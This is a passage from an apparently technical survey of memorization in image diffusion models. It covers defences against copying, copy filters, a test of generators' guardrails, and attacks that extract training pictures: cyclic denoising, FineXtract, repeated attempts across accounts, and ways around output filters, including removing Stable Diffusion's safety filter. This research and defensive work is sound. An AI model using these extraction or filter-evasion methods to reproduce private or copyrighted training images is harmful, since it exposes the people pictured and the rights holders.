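For verbatim prompts, GUARD's similarity score of 0.08 is about what ordinary captions give. Template copying on version 1.4 is much harder to reduce: every method left an average similarity of at least 0.48, and adjusting the starting noise did slightly better than GUARD. With settings tuned for prompt alignment instead of low similarity, GUARD left 0.21 for verbatim prompts, 0.67 for templates on version 1.4 and 0.56 for templates on version 2.0. These figures also somewhat overstate how well the defences would work in practice, because an operator does not know in advance which kind of prompt a user has entered, so cannot choose the settings to match.

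Ren and colleagues' method does not apply to Stable Diffusion 3, whose network is a transformer with a different structure. GUARD does apply to it, and cut the average score from 0.34 to 0.17, while alignment fell from 0.213 to 0.181. But the images scored too low to count as copies even without GUARD, so the result does not show that GUARD prevented copying.

An operator would like to run such a defence on every prompt and skip the detector, but the full method could make ordinary images follow their prompts less closely. The researchers tried the weakened attention on 200 ordinary captions and found no significant change in similarity, alignment or quality, but they left out the push. If the program finds no suspicious places, N⁺ equals the ordinary guess with the prompt, and the formula reduces to normal guidance with strength s − r. At s = 7.5 and r = 2, that is 5.5. On version 2.0 the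 researchers tried values of r up to 6, which would leave an ordinary prompt with a strength of only 1.5.

### Detecting copies during denoising

*Broken Memories* describes a method that intervenes only when an image starts to go wrong. The paper reports that memorized prompts often give visibly damaged images, with broken details or oversharpened edges, under the default sampler of Stable Diffusion 1. Guidance overshoots for these prompts, so each step changes the image too much, and the sampler carries the error forward by reusing predictions from earlier steps. Other samplers can produce a clean-looking copy, but the changes during generation are just as abnormal.

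The researchers ran 50 ordinary prompts and recorded the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of the size of the change at each step t. For a new image whose change at that step is δₜ, they compute

score = | ‖δₜ‖ − μₜ | / σₜ

The program intervenes if this score and a similar one for the estimated finished picture are both too high in the early steps. In mild cases, it scales the estimated picture back to its normal size during those steps, and limits the size of the noisy image only when a step's change is out of range. In severe cases, it continues these corrections through the last step and also limits the change at each step. Applying the full set of limits to mild cases made the images worse and brought back traces of the copied picture.

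Generation never has to restart, and the extra work takes about 0.01 seconds, whereas adjusting the embedding raised the time per image from 1.7 to 2.5 seconds on the same hardware. In one example, an image that began differently after such an adjustment later drifted back towards the memorized picture. A program that checks every step can correct this drift.

The paper reports a detection AUC above 0.999, but this requires generating eight images per prompt and monitoring every step. With one image and the first three steps, the AUC is 0.988, and the detector catches 92% of memorized prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. Wen and colleagues' signal did equally well in the same test, so the new method's advantage is in correction rather than detection.

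After the correction, none of the images from Webster's prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored above 0.5. This is strong evidence against verbatim copying but weaker evidence against copied templates, which often score below 0.5 even without a defence.

Asthana and Belagiannis' detector works earlier, before denoising begins, and takes about 0.11 seconds per prompt. With one noise sample per prompt, it caught 93.5% of memorized prompts on version 1.4 at a 1% false alarm rate, against 89.6% for Wen and colleagues' signal. On version 2.0 the figures were 79.1% and 73.9%. To prevent copying, they adjust the embedding before generation, as Wen and colleagues do, but to reduce their own detection score. On the MemBench prompts, the resulting images resembled the training images less than those from Wen and colleagues' method, at the same alignment with the prompt.

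### A statistical re-audit of the defences

Most of these results are average scores or counts of images above a fixed threshold. Neither measures how often an image the model has not memorized would score equally well. *The Null Is the Hard Part* re-tested several defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method that controls the rate of these false positives.

The researchers built on their audit of 61 MemBench pictures, which compares the median SSCD score of each picture's generated images with the same score for 300 control pictures that the model has not memorized. If m of the controls score at least as high as the picture under test, its p-value is

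p = (1 + m) / 301

A small p-value means that an ordinary picture would rarely score so high. But if none of the 61 pictures were memorized, accepting every p-value below 5% would still produce about three false discoveries. The researchers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the certified pictures to at most 5%. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/61, and certify every picture up to that position as memorized.

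In testing, each defence was applied to both the memorized prompts and the control captions. The table compares the audit with MemBench's usual rule, which flags a picture if any image generated from its prompts scores above 0.5.

| Defence | Pictures flagged by the 0.5 rule | Pictures certified by the audit | Images above 0.5, of 1,811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 36 | 447 |
| Four random tokens | 22 | 11 | 171 |
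| Four random numbers | 22 | 10 | 181 |
| Attention rescaling, C = 1.1 | 17 | 6 | 114 |
| Adjusted embedding, usual target | 21 | 0 | 73 |
| Adjusted embedding, stricter target | 9 | 0 | 21 |

Measured by the usual rule, most of the defences roughly halve memorization. In the audit, inserting random tokens or numbers makes about two thirds of the 36 certified pictures undetectable. Rescaling attention does the same for five sixths of them, and adjusting the embedding does it for all of them.

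Losing certification does not prove that the model copies a picture less, so the researchers also compared the similarity scores directly. The defences made typical outputs much less similar to the training pictures. The median similarity fell for all 36 pictures under every defence, typically by 0.26 to 0.43, while the scores of the control captions barely changed.

The two columns differ so much mainly because the rule is based on the highest score and the audit uses the median. Under the usual setting for adjusted embeddings, 21 pictures still gave at least one image scoring above 0.5, typically in about 8% of attempts. Occasional copies hardly affect a median, but if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of producing one, a user who tried 25 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one.

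The audit can also miss a few strongly copied pictures. With 300 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/301, or about 0.00332. Suppose four pictures beat every control and the other 57 look ordinary. The limit at the fourth position is 0.05 × 4/61, or about 0.00328, so the procedure certifies none of them. If a fifth picture also beat every control, the procedure would certify all five. Adding control captions would lower the smallest possible p-value, but generating more images per caption would not.

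The choice of comparison picture also affects the result. On Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers first compared each prompt's images with the picture paired with its caption, and certified nothing. But 1,184 of the 1,576 images scored above 0.5 against some picture in the suspect set, because the model was reproducing shared layouts. When they compared each prompt's images with the whole set, 189 of 197 prompts stood out from the controls. They treat that count as descriptive because the controls were general captions and the suspects were mostly pictures of flooring.

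A result of zero also does not rule out memorized pictures outside the list of 61. It cannot show that a picture is gone from the weights either, because none of these defences changes the weights. The researchers used the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for every row of the table, and the audit certified 36 pictures when the program did not adjust the embeddings and none when it did.

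## Monitoring outputs: copy filters and the refusals of image generators

An operator can also leave generation unchanged and check each finished picture before the user sees it. This check could catch the occasional copies that other defences miss, such as those that 21 of the audited pictures still produced after the program adjusted the embedding.

Most copy filters work the same way. In advance, the program runs every picture it should protect through an image encoder, a network such as CLIP or SSCD that turns a picture into a vector. It scales each vector to length 1 and stores them as the rows of a table R, the index. When the generator finishes an image, the same encoder turns it into a vector e, and the program computes

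s = R · e / ‖e‖

A copy filter computes the cosine similarity between a new image and each picture in an index of protected pictures, and blocks the image if the highest score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 and scores of 0.12, 0.81 and 0.30, it would block the image because of the second score.

The encoder runs only once per generated image, regardless of how many pictures the index holds, and the multiplication is fast. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can also judge whether two images are too similar, but it has to run separately for every pair.

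### False alarms outnumber copies

As with the detectors for memorized prompts, most alarms are false because copies are rare. Suppose a service generates a million images, 100 of which are copies, and its filter catches 95% of the copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It stops 95 copies but also blocks about 1,000 images that are not copies, so fewer than one in eleven blocked images is a copy. For half of the blocked images to be copies, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

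A false alarm does little harm if the program then generates another image from a new seed, because an ordinary prompt will give a different picture. A memorized prompt gives the same picture for nearly every seed, so the filter would keep blocking attempts until the operator refused the request or changed the prompt. If the filter misses one copy, it will probably also miss the nearly identical copies from other seeds, so the five missed copies may all show the same picture.

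### Which pictures to index

An index of the whole training set covers every picture the model could have memorized, including private photographs whose subjects don't know a company used them. It would take up about 2.7 terabytes for Mage-Flow's 1.3 billion pictures, at 512 numbers per picture and four bytes per number. An operator could index only the pictures with many duplicates, since Stable Diffusion mostly copied those. But the filter would miss any memorized picture that was unique in the data, like the three that researchers extracted from Imagen.

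The alternative is to index only works whose owners have asked for protection, which does nothing for people who never asked. This list is much shorter, and the operator can add a new film character on the day it appears without training anything.

The right threshold also depends on the size of the index. Even for an image that copies nothing, the best match among a billion pictures will usually score higher than the best match among a hundred. An operator who enlarges the index therefore has to raise the threshold, which makes the filter miss more copies.

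### EDGE-Shield: checking during denoising

A filter that waits for the finished picture wastes the computation spent on every image it blocks. Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-Shield*, describe one that checks the image while it forms. They tested it on two recent models, Z-Image-Turbo and Qwen-Image, which predict the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. If u runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture x, the partly formed image is

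z = u · x + (1 − u) · ε

and the network learns to predict v = x − ε. Adding (1 − u) · v to z cancels the noise, which gives an estimate of the finished picture at any step:

x̂ = z + (1 − u) · v

The program turns this estimate into pixels, embeds it and compares it with the index. When the researchers embedded the noisy image instead of the estimate, the filter did no better than chance during the first three steps of Z-Image-Turbo.

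How early the filter can check an image depends on the model. Z-Image-Turbo needs only nine steps, and its first estimate is clear enough to check. The filter returned a result 0.454 seconds after generation began, while methods that waited for the finished image took more than 2.1 seconds. Qwen-Image takes 50 steps, and its early estimates are too unclear, so the researchers checked it at step 25. That took about 12 seconds instead of 22 or more.

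The accuracy test used reference pictures of people, characters and artistic styles, each paired with one image generated from a prompt for that subject and another from an unrelated prompt. The AUC for telling the two kinds of image apart was 0.857 for Z-Image-Turbo and 0.844 for Qwen-Image. Asking a vision-language model to compare the finished pictures did almost as well, at 0.841 and 0.831, while pixel distance did worse than guessing.

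The filter did much better on faces and characters than on styles. On one of the two test collections it scored 0.988 for both faces and characters. On the other it scored about 0.85 for faces and 0.83 for characters, but only 0.645 for styles. The researchers think this is because two pictures in one style have less distinctive vectors than two pictures of one face.

The test was also fairly easy, because unrelated prompts rarely give an image that looks like the reference, whereas a real service would have to tell Mickey Mouse from any other cartoon mouse. The researchers tried at most 140 subjects at once. The time per check hardly rose as they added references, but they left indexes of tens of thousands of references to future work.

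These results concern recognizable subjects, not copies of training pictures. The researchers did not test an early check against verbatim copies, but it might work even better on them, because the first estimate for a memorized prompt is already close to the training picture.

### LCMem: copies and new pictures of the same person

*LCMem* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2025) addresses a privacy risk that could arise if a hospital shared artificial X-rays instead of real ones. The generator could expose a patient either by copying a training image or by producing a new image of the same patient. Copy detectors such as SSCD miss the second case. Re-identification networks, which learn to tell whether two images show the same person, often fail once an image is blurred or compressed.

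LCMem is a single network trained in two stages to recognise both the same person in different pictures and altered copies of the same picture. First, a teacher network learned from faces, chest X-rays and other images to give pictures of the same person similar vectors. Then a copy of it, the student, learned to give a blurred, rotated or noisy picture the same vector that the teacher gives the clean original. Both networks work on the compressed form in which the generator builds a picture, so the program can check a picture without first converting it to pixels.

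The researchers set each method's threshold so that it wrongly rejected 5% of new images. The table shows the percentage each method caught of the images it should have caught, averaged over five collections. "Degraded" images are ones the researchers altered, for example by blurring, rotating or compressing them.

| Method | Degraded copies | Other pictures of the same person | Degraded other pictures |
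|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 48.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Perceptual hash | 56.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Best re-identification network | 43.0% | 44.4% | 6.3% |
| LCMem, teacher | 48.1% | 49.6% | 13.4% |
| LCMem, student | 69.6% | 43.3% | 20.6% |

SSCD caught fewer than half of the degraded copies, although its AUC on them was 0.996. The AUC measures how often a copy scores higher than a random unrelated pair of pictures. A filter compares each image with the whole training set, so its threshold has to be above the closest accidental match for an innocent image. A filter can therefore have a high AUC and still work badly in practice.

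At these rates, a service that generated a million images with 100 degraded copies among them would stop about 70 copies and block 50,000 innocent images. Blocking that many would be unacceptable for a public image generator, but a hospital building a fixed collection can generate 5% more images to replace them. It could also use a much stricter threshold. When Dombrowski and colleagues rejected 90% of new images, which meant generating ten for each one kept, the student caught between 92% and 99.7% of the degraded copies in four of the five collections. They say that such a filter reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it.

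Checking one image against 122,825 training pictures took 1.3 milliseconds on one graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion, checking against 1.3 billion pictures would take about 14 seconds, so a large service would need many processors or a search limited to clusters of similar pictures. A search limited to clusters misses matches that fall into a different cluster, a problem OpenAI also met when it removed duplicates.

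LCMem can also check images during generation. In a test on celebrity portraits, at least 99.5% of the partly formed images were recognizable as their final versions after 20 of 32 steps. This shows that the filter could stop a copy before the image is finished, but the researchers compared each image only with its own final version, not with the whole index.

### What near-copy thresholds miss

The best threshold depends on the encoder. In EDGE-Shield, a threshold of about 0.7 worked best with CLIP and about 0.4 with the encoder that gave the highest accuracy. But adjusting the threshold can't fix a score that measures something other than what people regard as copying.

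*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores with human judgement on 4,000 pairs of images. People rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as infringing. Even at the threshold that best balanced missed copies against false alarms, SSCD agreed with the human verdict on only 43.65% of the pairs. The paper's figures imply that SSCD flagged about three quarters of all pairs, and that people had judged only about 30% of the flagged pairs to be infringing.

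They also collected 60 generated pictures of ten cartoon characters and 60 of ten artworks, half of them infringing. SSCD correctly classified 58% of the cartoon pictures, little better than chance, and 90% of the artworks. A copy detector learns to recognize a particular picture, such as an artwork, but a character can appear in any pose.

Their own method uses the vision-language model GPT-4o. Separate runs of the model first list the elements of both pictures and discard the generic ones. Three copies then score the similarity of what remains, and can revise their scores after reading one another's reasons. The method was right for 92% of the cartoon pictures, 93% of the artworks and 76% of the 4,000 pairs. It would be far too slow to run against a whole index, but an operator could use it on the few images that a quick search has flagged.

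The result of a similarity check can also guide a new attempt. When their method rated an image too similar, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite the prompt to reduce the similarity and generated a new image, up to ten times. On 200 memorized pictures, the average infringement score fell from 0.87 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for Wen and colleagues' adjusted embedding, at slightly lower prompt alignment. However, this test was not independent, because the rewriting aimed to lower the same score.

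Partial copies are harder to catch because template copies often score well below the threshold. Splitting each image into tiles and searching for each tile would help, but it would multiply the size of the index and flag images that aren't copies. In the earlier example of two different shoes on the same grey background, 14 of the 16 tiles match exactly.

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested a filter that checks a language model's output as it is written, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Whenever the next token would complete a ten-token sequence in the filter's index of the training text, the filter makes the model choose another, so the output never contains a verbatim copy of ten or more tokens from that index.

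The index is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an entry but sometimes reports one that is not there. The researchers included only sequences that occurred at least ten times, so the index for 800 gigabytes of text took up 1.6 gigabytes, whereas indexing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

The filter blocked every indexed sequence, but memorized text still got through. The model made spelling errors, changed the punctuation or replaced "and" with "&", and then continued with the memorized passage. Changing one token in every ten or so was enough to get past the filter, and a reader would hardly notice. The researchers also counted near-copies from models without a filter, using a common measure of overlap between texts. In the worst case they found twice as many near-copies as exact ones, so a filter for exact matches would have missed about half of the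 copying.

A looser definition of copying would catch more but would also block text that nobody would call copied. The researchers warn that their own threshold for near-copies probably misses some copies and flags some text that isn't copied. Users can also find ways around such filters.

Image filters already have to look for near-copies, because a generator almost never reproduces every pixel exactly. But generating again until an image passes tends to select images just below the filter's threshold. The ten images from one prompt described earlier had scores between 0.35 and 0.74. A filter set at 0.7 would block two of them and accept the one that scored 0.66, although a person might well call it a copy. The text filter has the same effect more strongly, because it pushes the model towards the nearest wording that the filter does not block.

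### Sony AI's test of fourteen generators

Companies seldom publish how their filters work, so outsiders have to infer it from what the generators refuse. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026), a study from Sony AI, tested fourteen image generators with the same 1,809 prompts. Eleven were hosted models. The other three, FLUX.1-dev, PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, have open weights, and the researchers ran them on their own computers.

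The prompts covered 201 celebrities, cartoon characters, superheroes, video game characters and company logos, with nine for each. Three named the subject, and two of those also described it. The other six only described it, in keywords or sentences. One prompt for Wonder Woman listed a golden lasso, a tiara and a star emblem but not her name.

The researchers generated two images for each prompt that a generator did not refuse. A vision-language model judged whether each image contained any recognizable character, celebrity or logo. The table gives the share of prompts each generator refused and the rate at which it produced recognizable content, counting refused prompts as producing none.

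| Generator | Access | Refused | Recognizable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Local | 0% | 34% |
| PixArt-Sigma | Local | 0% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Local | 0% | 44% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Hosted | 1% | 41% |
| Stable Image Core | Hosted | 1% | 42% |
| Stable Image Ultra | Hosted | 1% | 38% |
| Imagen 4 | Hosted | 5% | 49% |
| Imagen 3 | Hosted | 6% | 44% |
| DALL·E 3 | Hosted | 11% | 18% |
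| Nano Banana | Hosted | 11% | 45% |
| GPT Image 1 | Hosted | 16% | 40% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | Hosted | 31% | 19% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | Hosted | 37% | 14% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | Hosted | 50% | 17% |

Hosted generators refused about 15% of prompts on average, but still produced recognizable content 33% of the time, compared with 38% for local ones. Four hosted generators stayed below 20%, while the other seven averaged 43%, more than the local models. Operators can filter images on hosted generators, but many did little to filter this kind of content.

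DALL·E 3 refused only 11% of prompts but produced recognizable content in just 18% of cases, about the same rate as generators that refused three or four times as often. One likely reason is that OpenAI rewrites prompts, which can prevent a likeness without a refusal. The researchers could not confirm this. They also could not measure how much the filters themselves reduced recognizable content, because they could not switch them off and compare.

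Runway's generator and the two from Amazon refused about 80% of the prompts that named the subject. Many of the named prompts they accepted asked for logos, which they hardly ever refused. Across all fourteen generators, prompts with a name produced recognizable content about half the time, compared with 27–28% for descriptions alone. Hoag and colleagues think the three strictest generators probably combine a list of blocked names with a classifier that checks finished images.

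When described but not named, superheroes appeared in nearly half the cases and celebrities in only about 8%. A golden lasso and a tiara point to one character, whereas short dark hair and blue eyes fit many actors.

Several features of the test could have distorted these rates:

- The vision-language model agreed with human labels on only 68% of a separate set of images. It tended to see protected content where there was none, so the rates of recognizable content may be too high.
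- Prompts that named a subject also gave its category and origin, such as "DC Comics", which may have triggered extra refusals.
- The generators' error codes showed that a content filter had refused a request, but not why, or whether it had objected to the prompt or to the finished image. Nano Banana's code did not even show that much.

The researchers point out that the test also did not measure copying of training images. A drawing of Wonder Woman in a new pose counts as recognizable content, even though the model copied no particular picture. An exact copy of a stranger's holiday photograph would not count, because the vision-language model would not recognize the person. A generator that refuses every famous name could still reproduce memorized photographs of private people.

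Newer systems check more thoroughly, but their published reports leave the same gap. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes two layers of checks. Language models first check the request and refuse it if it breaks the rules. A second model, trained to reason about the content rules, then checks all the text and images that go into the generator, as well as the finished picture. When OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, about 1.1% of the prompts got such an image past the filters on one of its two new models, and 1.4% did on the other.

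The test categories include sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, but not copyright or copied training images. OpenAI also does not describe comparing outputs with an index of pictures. A model that checks an image against written rules can recognize a famous character, but it cannot detect that an ordinary-looking portrait matches one in the training data.

None of the three local models in Sony AI's test refused any prompts. Some downloadable models come with a filter, as Stable Diffusion did for sexual images, but the person running the model decides whether to use it.

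## What changes when the weights are published

A defence that runs during generation works only if the person running the model leaves it on. *Finding NeMo* bases its case against such defences on this point. A developer who runs a model in a secure environment and monitors it constantly can change the prompts or block the copies. Once the model is public, neither measure works, because anyone running a downloaded copy can turn them off. Stable Diffusion is the obvious case to examine, since anyone can download it and many developers have built other models on it.

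### Which defences are in the file

Someone who downloads Stable Diffusion gets three sets of weights: the text encoder, the image network, and the network that turns the compressed result into pixels. An ordinary program connects them and runs the generation steps. Generating an image doesn't change the weights, so a defence is part of the published model only if it changed how the model was trained or edited the weights afterwards.

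| Defence | Where it is | How a local user avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates, dropping pictures during training, differentially private training | Weights | No setting turns it off |
| Random words, rewritten prompts | Code | Enters the prompt unchanged |
| Adjusted embedding, different padding | Code | Uses the text encoder's usual output |
| Rescaled attention | Code | Uses the standard attention formula |
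| Delayed or reversed guidance, GUARD | Code | Uses the standard guidance formula |
| Corrections during denoising | Code | Deletes the corrections |
| Copy filter | Code and an index of pictures | Saves the picture without checking it |

Of these, only the training methods in the first row travel with the weights, and deduplication is the one that developers use routinely.

Some of the other methods act deep inside the network but leave its weights unchanged. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* describes a defence that identifies the heads involved in copying separately for each prompt and changes only their output for that image. GUARD does not change the weights either.

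*You Don't Need All That Attention*, which introduced GUARD, acknowledges that methods of this kind don't try to erase memorized images, and that an attacker with the weights can still retrieve them. The paper defends the approach for models that users can reach only through prompts, where the researchers expect it to balance computation, copying and image quality better than retraining does.

According to *Broken Memories*, many defences restart with a changed prompt or embedding only after they detect a suspicious image, partly or completely formed. A hosted service can discard that first attempt before the user sees it, but a user running the model on their own computer can keep it.

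The safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1 was optional in the same way. It was a separate network that checked finished pictures for sexual content and blanked out the ones it flagged. The image network did not depend on it, so a user could remove the filter with a small change to the program and still generate pictures. Even when it was running, the filter did not compare pictures with the training data, so it could not detect that a portrait or product photograph had been copied.

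Optional defences still help people who do not want copies, since many users never change the default settings. But people run Stable Diffusion through many different programs, and the developer of each one would have to include the defence.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a defence lets one copy through per 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one copy in N attempts is

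1 − 0.99^N

If each generated image independently has a 1% chance of being a copy, the chance of getting at least one copy is 18% after 20 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. Carlini and colleagues generated 500 images for each caption in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. At 1.7 seconds per image, the speed that *Broken Memories* measured without a defence, 500 attempts take about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

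The operator of a hosted model can limit attempts. If each user gets 20 attempts at similar prompts, the chance of getting a copied training image stays at 18%. The operator can also log prompts, notice that someone has entered the same caption hundreds of times, and close the account. But a limit per account is easy to get around, because 25 accounts with 20 attempts each make 500 attempts.

The operator can also add a copy filter, but a real filter tends to miss the same pictures every time. If it always recognizes 95% of the memorized pictures and never recognizes the other 5%, the chance of getting a copy of a given picture in 500 attempts is zero for most pictures and 99.3% for the rest. If the filter instead caught 95% of copies at random, one attempt in 2,000 would succeed, and 500 attempts would have a 22% chance of producing a copy.

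Someone who runs the model locally can generate any number of images, and the provider has no log of them. This hardly matters for defences in the code, because the user can turn them off before the first attempt. It matters more for defences in the weights. A deduplicated model might still copy some picture once in 100 attempts, and a test like OpenAI's, which generated one image per caption, would miss that copy 99% of the time.

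An attacker who does not know the original picture also has to recognize a generated image as a copy. Carlini and colleagues looked for at least ten matching images. If only one image in 100 is a copy, 500 attempts rarely produce that many. With 2,000 attempts, the expected number of copies is 20, and the chance of getting at least ten is above 99%. Generating 2,000 images takes about an hour.

### Control over the noise

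A local user can also stop the denoising halfway, alter the noisy image, or start from a chosen picture. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, used this control to recover memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any prompts or captions. Their method works as follows:

1. Start from any picture, or from random noise.
2. Add noise up to a chosen level γ, where 0 means no noise and 1 means almost nothing but noise.
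3. Remove the noise completely, using an empty prompt.
4. Use the result as the starting picture for the next cycle, and repeat 10,000 times.

The program measures how similar each result is to the one before. If the similarity stays close to 1 for a long time, the process is stuck on one picture, and the researchers inspect it. They took the idea from the physics of disordered solids, which settle into increasingly stable arrangements when repeatedly deformed.

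With little noise, the process ends in blank frames or moving stripes. Moderate amounts produce logos and the placeholder images of online shops, and larger amounts produce product photographs and furnished rooms. Near γ = 1, each cycle erases almost everything, so the results are nearly independent of one another.

In one run with γ = 0.86, the process stayed on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then moved to a room with a white sofa and stayed there for about as long. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping websites, where sellers insert different artworks into the same photograph. Somepalli and colleagues had already traced both scenes to duplicated pictures in LAION, so these two are well-established cases of memorization. The evidence is weaker for some of the other pictures, because a reverse image search shows only that a picture is on the web.

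The method takes much less computation than generating 175 million images. At γ = 0.86, each cycle uses 43 of the usual 50 denoising steps, so 10,000 cycles take as much computation as generating 8,600 ordinary images without guidance. All the experiments together took less than 1,000 hours on a single graphics processor.

Many prompt-based defences would have no effect on this attack even if the user left them running, because the prompt is empty. The two predictions that Wen and colleagues compare are then identical, so their detection signal is zero, and defences that rewrite the prompt have no words to change.

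To check that stuck pictures indicate memorization, Sharma and Martiniani started some runs with known memorized prompts and then removed the prompt. In four of five runs, the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz stayed in place for all 1,000 remaining cycles. With "Abbey Road album cover", a prompt they had guessed, the model drew varying versions of the zebra crossing, which disappeared within a few cycles after they removed the prompt.

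But the pictures for two of the known memorized prompts, one about the footballer Freddy Adu and one about Netflix, did not last 1,000 cycles in any of the five runs. The method therefore finds the most stable memorized pictures and can miss others. Sharma and Martiniani did not measure what share of all memorized pictures it finds.

The attack does not work directly on a hosted service that returns only finished pictures. A service that lets users upload a picture and choose how strongly to alter it may offer something close to a single cycle, but its operator could limit how often a user feeds the result back in.

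### Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original

With the weights, a user can also train the model further and compute gradients, which can guide a search for an adversarial embedding. Sharma and Martiniani describe an earlier attack, SIDE, that sorts a model's outputs into clusters and trains a classifier or a small add-on to steer generation towards one cluster at a time.

Further training also creates a new kind of leak. Many people fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a few pictures so that it can draw a particular person, object or style, and upload the result to websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. There are two common methods. DreamBooth changes most of the weights, while LoRA leaves them alone and trains a small add-on. For a table of weights with m rows and n columns, the add-on is

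ΔW = B · A

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r is small. With m = n = 1,000 and r = 8, the add-on holds 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, recover some of the fine-tuning pictures by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They call their method FineXtract. It treats the fine-tuned model as a mixture of the original model and the new pictures:

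p′ ∝ p^(1 − λ) · q^λ

Here p is the distribution of images that the original model generates, p′ is that of the fine-tuned model, and q is that of the new pictures. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of fine-tuning. Writing N and N′ for the noise guesses of the original and fine-tuned models, and w for 1/λ, this gives

guess for the new pictures = N′ + (w − 1) · (N′ − N)

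The formula exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, much as classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt. With w = 3, it adds twice the difference between the two models' predictions to the fine-tuned model's prediction. A second version of the formula also uses the captions of the new pictures.

The program generates 50 images for every picture in the fine-tuning set and groups them by SSCD score. It raises the threshold for a match until there are as many groups as training pictures, then keeps the most typical image from each group. The table shows the share of training pictures for which one of the kept images scored above 0.7 or above 0.6. The ten published models come from Hugging Face, and their training pictures are also available.

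| Fine-tuning | Score above 0.7 | Score above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, paintings by one artist | 6% | 22% |
| DreamBooth, photographs of one object | 25% | 45% |
| DreamBooth, published models | 13% | 38% |
| LoRA, paintings by one artist | 1% | 5% |
| LoRA, photographs of one object | 4% | 18% |
| LoRA, published models | 2% | 11% |

Wu and colleagues report recovering about 20% of the pictures in most cases, but this is true only at the looser threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the method recovered more than 20% in just one of the six settings. It still did better than ordinary guidance with the same number of images, which recovered 4% of the pictures from the published DreamBooth models.

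The test assumes that the attacker knows the captions and how many training images there were. Publishers sometimes include the captions, and Wu and colleagues could partly reconstruct missing ones from changes in the first fine-tuned layer.

The attack needs both models to predict the noise in the same noisy image at every step, so it can't be run through a host that returns only finished pictures. Defences that act during generation do not weaken it, because the attacker does not run them. Wu and colleagues also tried altering the pictures before fine-tuning. Cutting out patches lowered the share recovered at the 0.6 threshold from 35% to 8%, and random distortions lowered it to 3%, but both made the model's images largely unusable.

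### Copies in descendant models

A fine-tuned model can also reproduce pictures from the original model's training data, which the developer who fine-tuned it may never have seen. *The Null Is the Hard Part* repeated its audit of 61 pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which continues the training of version 1.4, and on Realistic Vision 5.1, a popular model that another developer fine-tuned from version 1.5. The audit certified 36 pictures as memorized in version 1.4, 35 in version 1.5 and 30 in Realistic Vision. All but one of those 30 were also among the 36 from version 1.4. If the two sets were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 18.

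Models can also memorize the same pictures because they trained on the same data. In another of the paper's experiments, two small models trained separately on the same 200 photographs, and both copied the same 109, compared with 83 expected by chance. The audit therefore cannot show whether version 1.5 inherited its copies from version 1.4 or learned them again. Inheritance is much more likely for Realistic Vision, whose developer had little reason to train on the same product photographs.

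Further training seems to have weakened the copying. The median similarity between generated images and the memorized pictures was 0.33 for version 1.4, 0.24 for version 1.5 and 0.18 for Realistic Vision. However, Webster had earlier found more exact copies in Realistic Vision than in the original Stable Diffusion, so a developer cannot count on fine-tuning to reduce them.

Distillation may reduce inheritance more. It trains a "student" model to do in a few steps what the original, the "teacher", does in many, and developers use it to make image generators faster. Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, studied a version in which the student f learns to predict the same finished picture from neighbouring points on the teacher's path from noise to image. Its loss is

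‖f(xₜ, t) − f(x′ₛ, s)‖²

where s is a slightly less noisy step than t, and x′ₛ is the image the teacher produces by going from t to s. The student starts with the teacher's weights, but it never trains directly on the ordinary denoising loss.

On 3,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, 21.7% of the teacher's images scored above 0.6 against a training picture, compared with 2.8% of the student's. With 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, the shares were 17.4% and 2.7%. Image quality stayed about the same. Jiang and Zou argue, from an analysis of a simplified network, that distillation suppresses the unstable patterns associated with memorization and keeps those that generalize.

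The effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much smaller. The researchers fine-tuned it on 200 pictures, repeating each ten times, and mixed in other pictures so that it would still generalize. In three versions of this test, average similarity fell from 0.36 to 0.34, 0.34 to 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.27, and the images also matched their prompts slightly less well. None of the teacher's images scored above 0.63, so the test does not show what distillation does to a picture that the teacher copies almost exactly.

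### A published file cannot be recalled

The operator of a hosted model can replace it for everyone, but the publisher of open weights can only release another file and ask people to use it. Restricting access to the old file does not stop others from sharing copies of it. The official release of Stable Diffusion 2 required users to log in by the time *The Null Is the Hard Part* audited the model, and the paper used an identical copy that someone else had put online.

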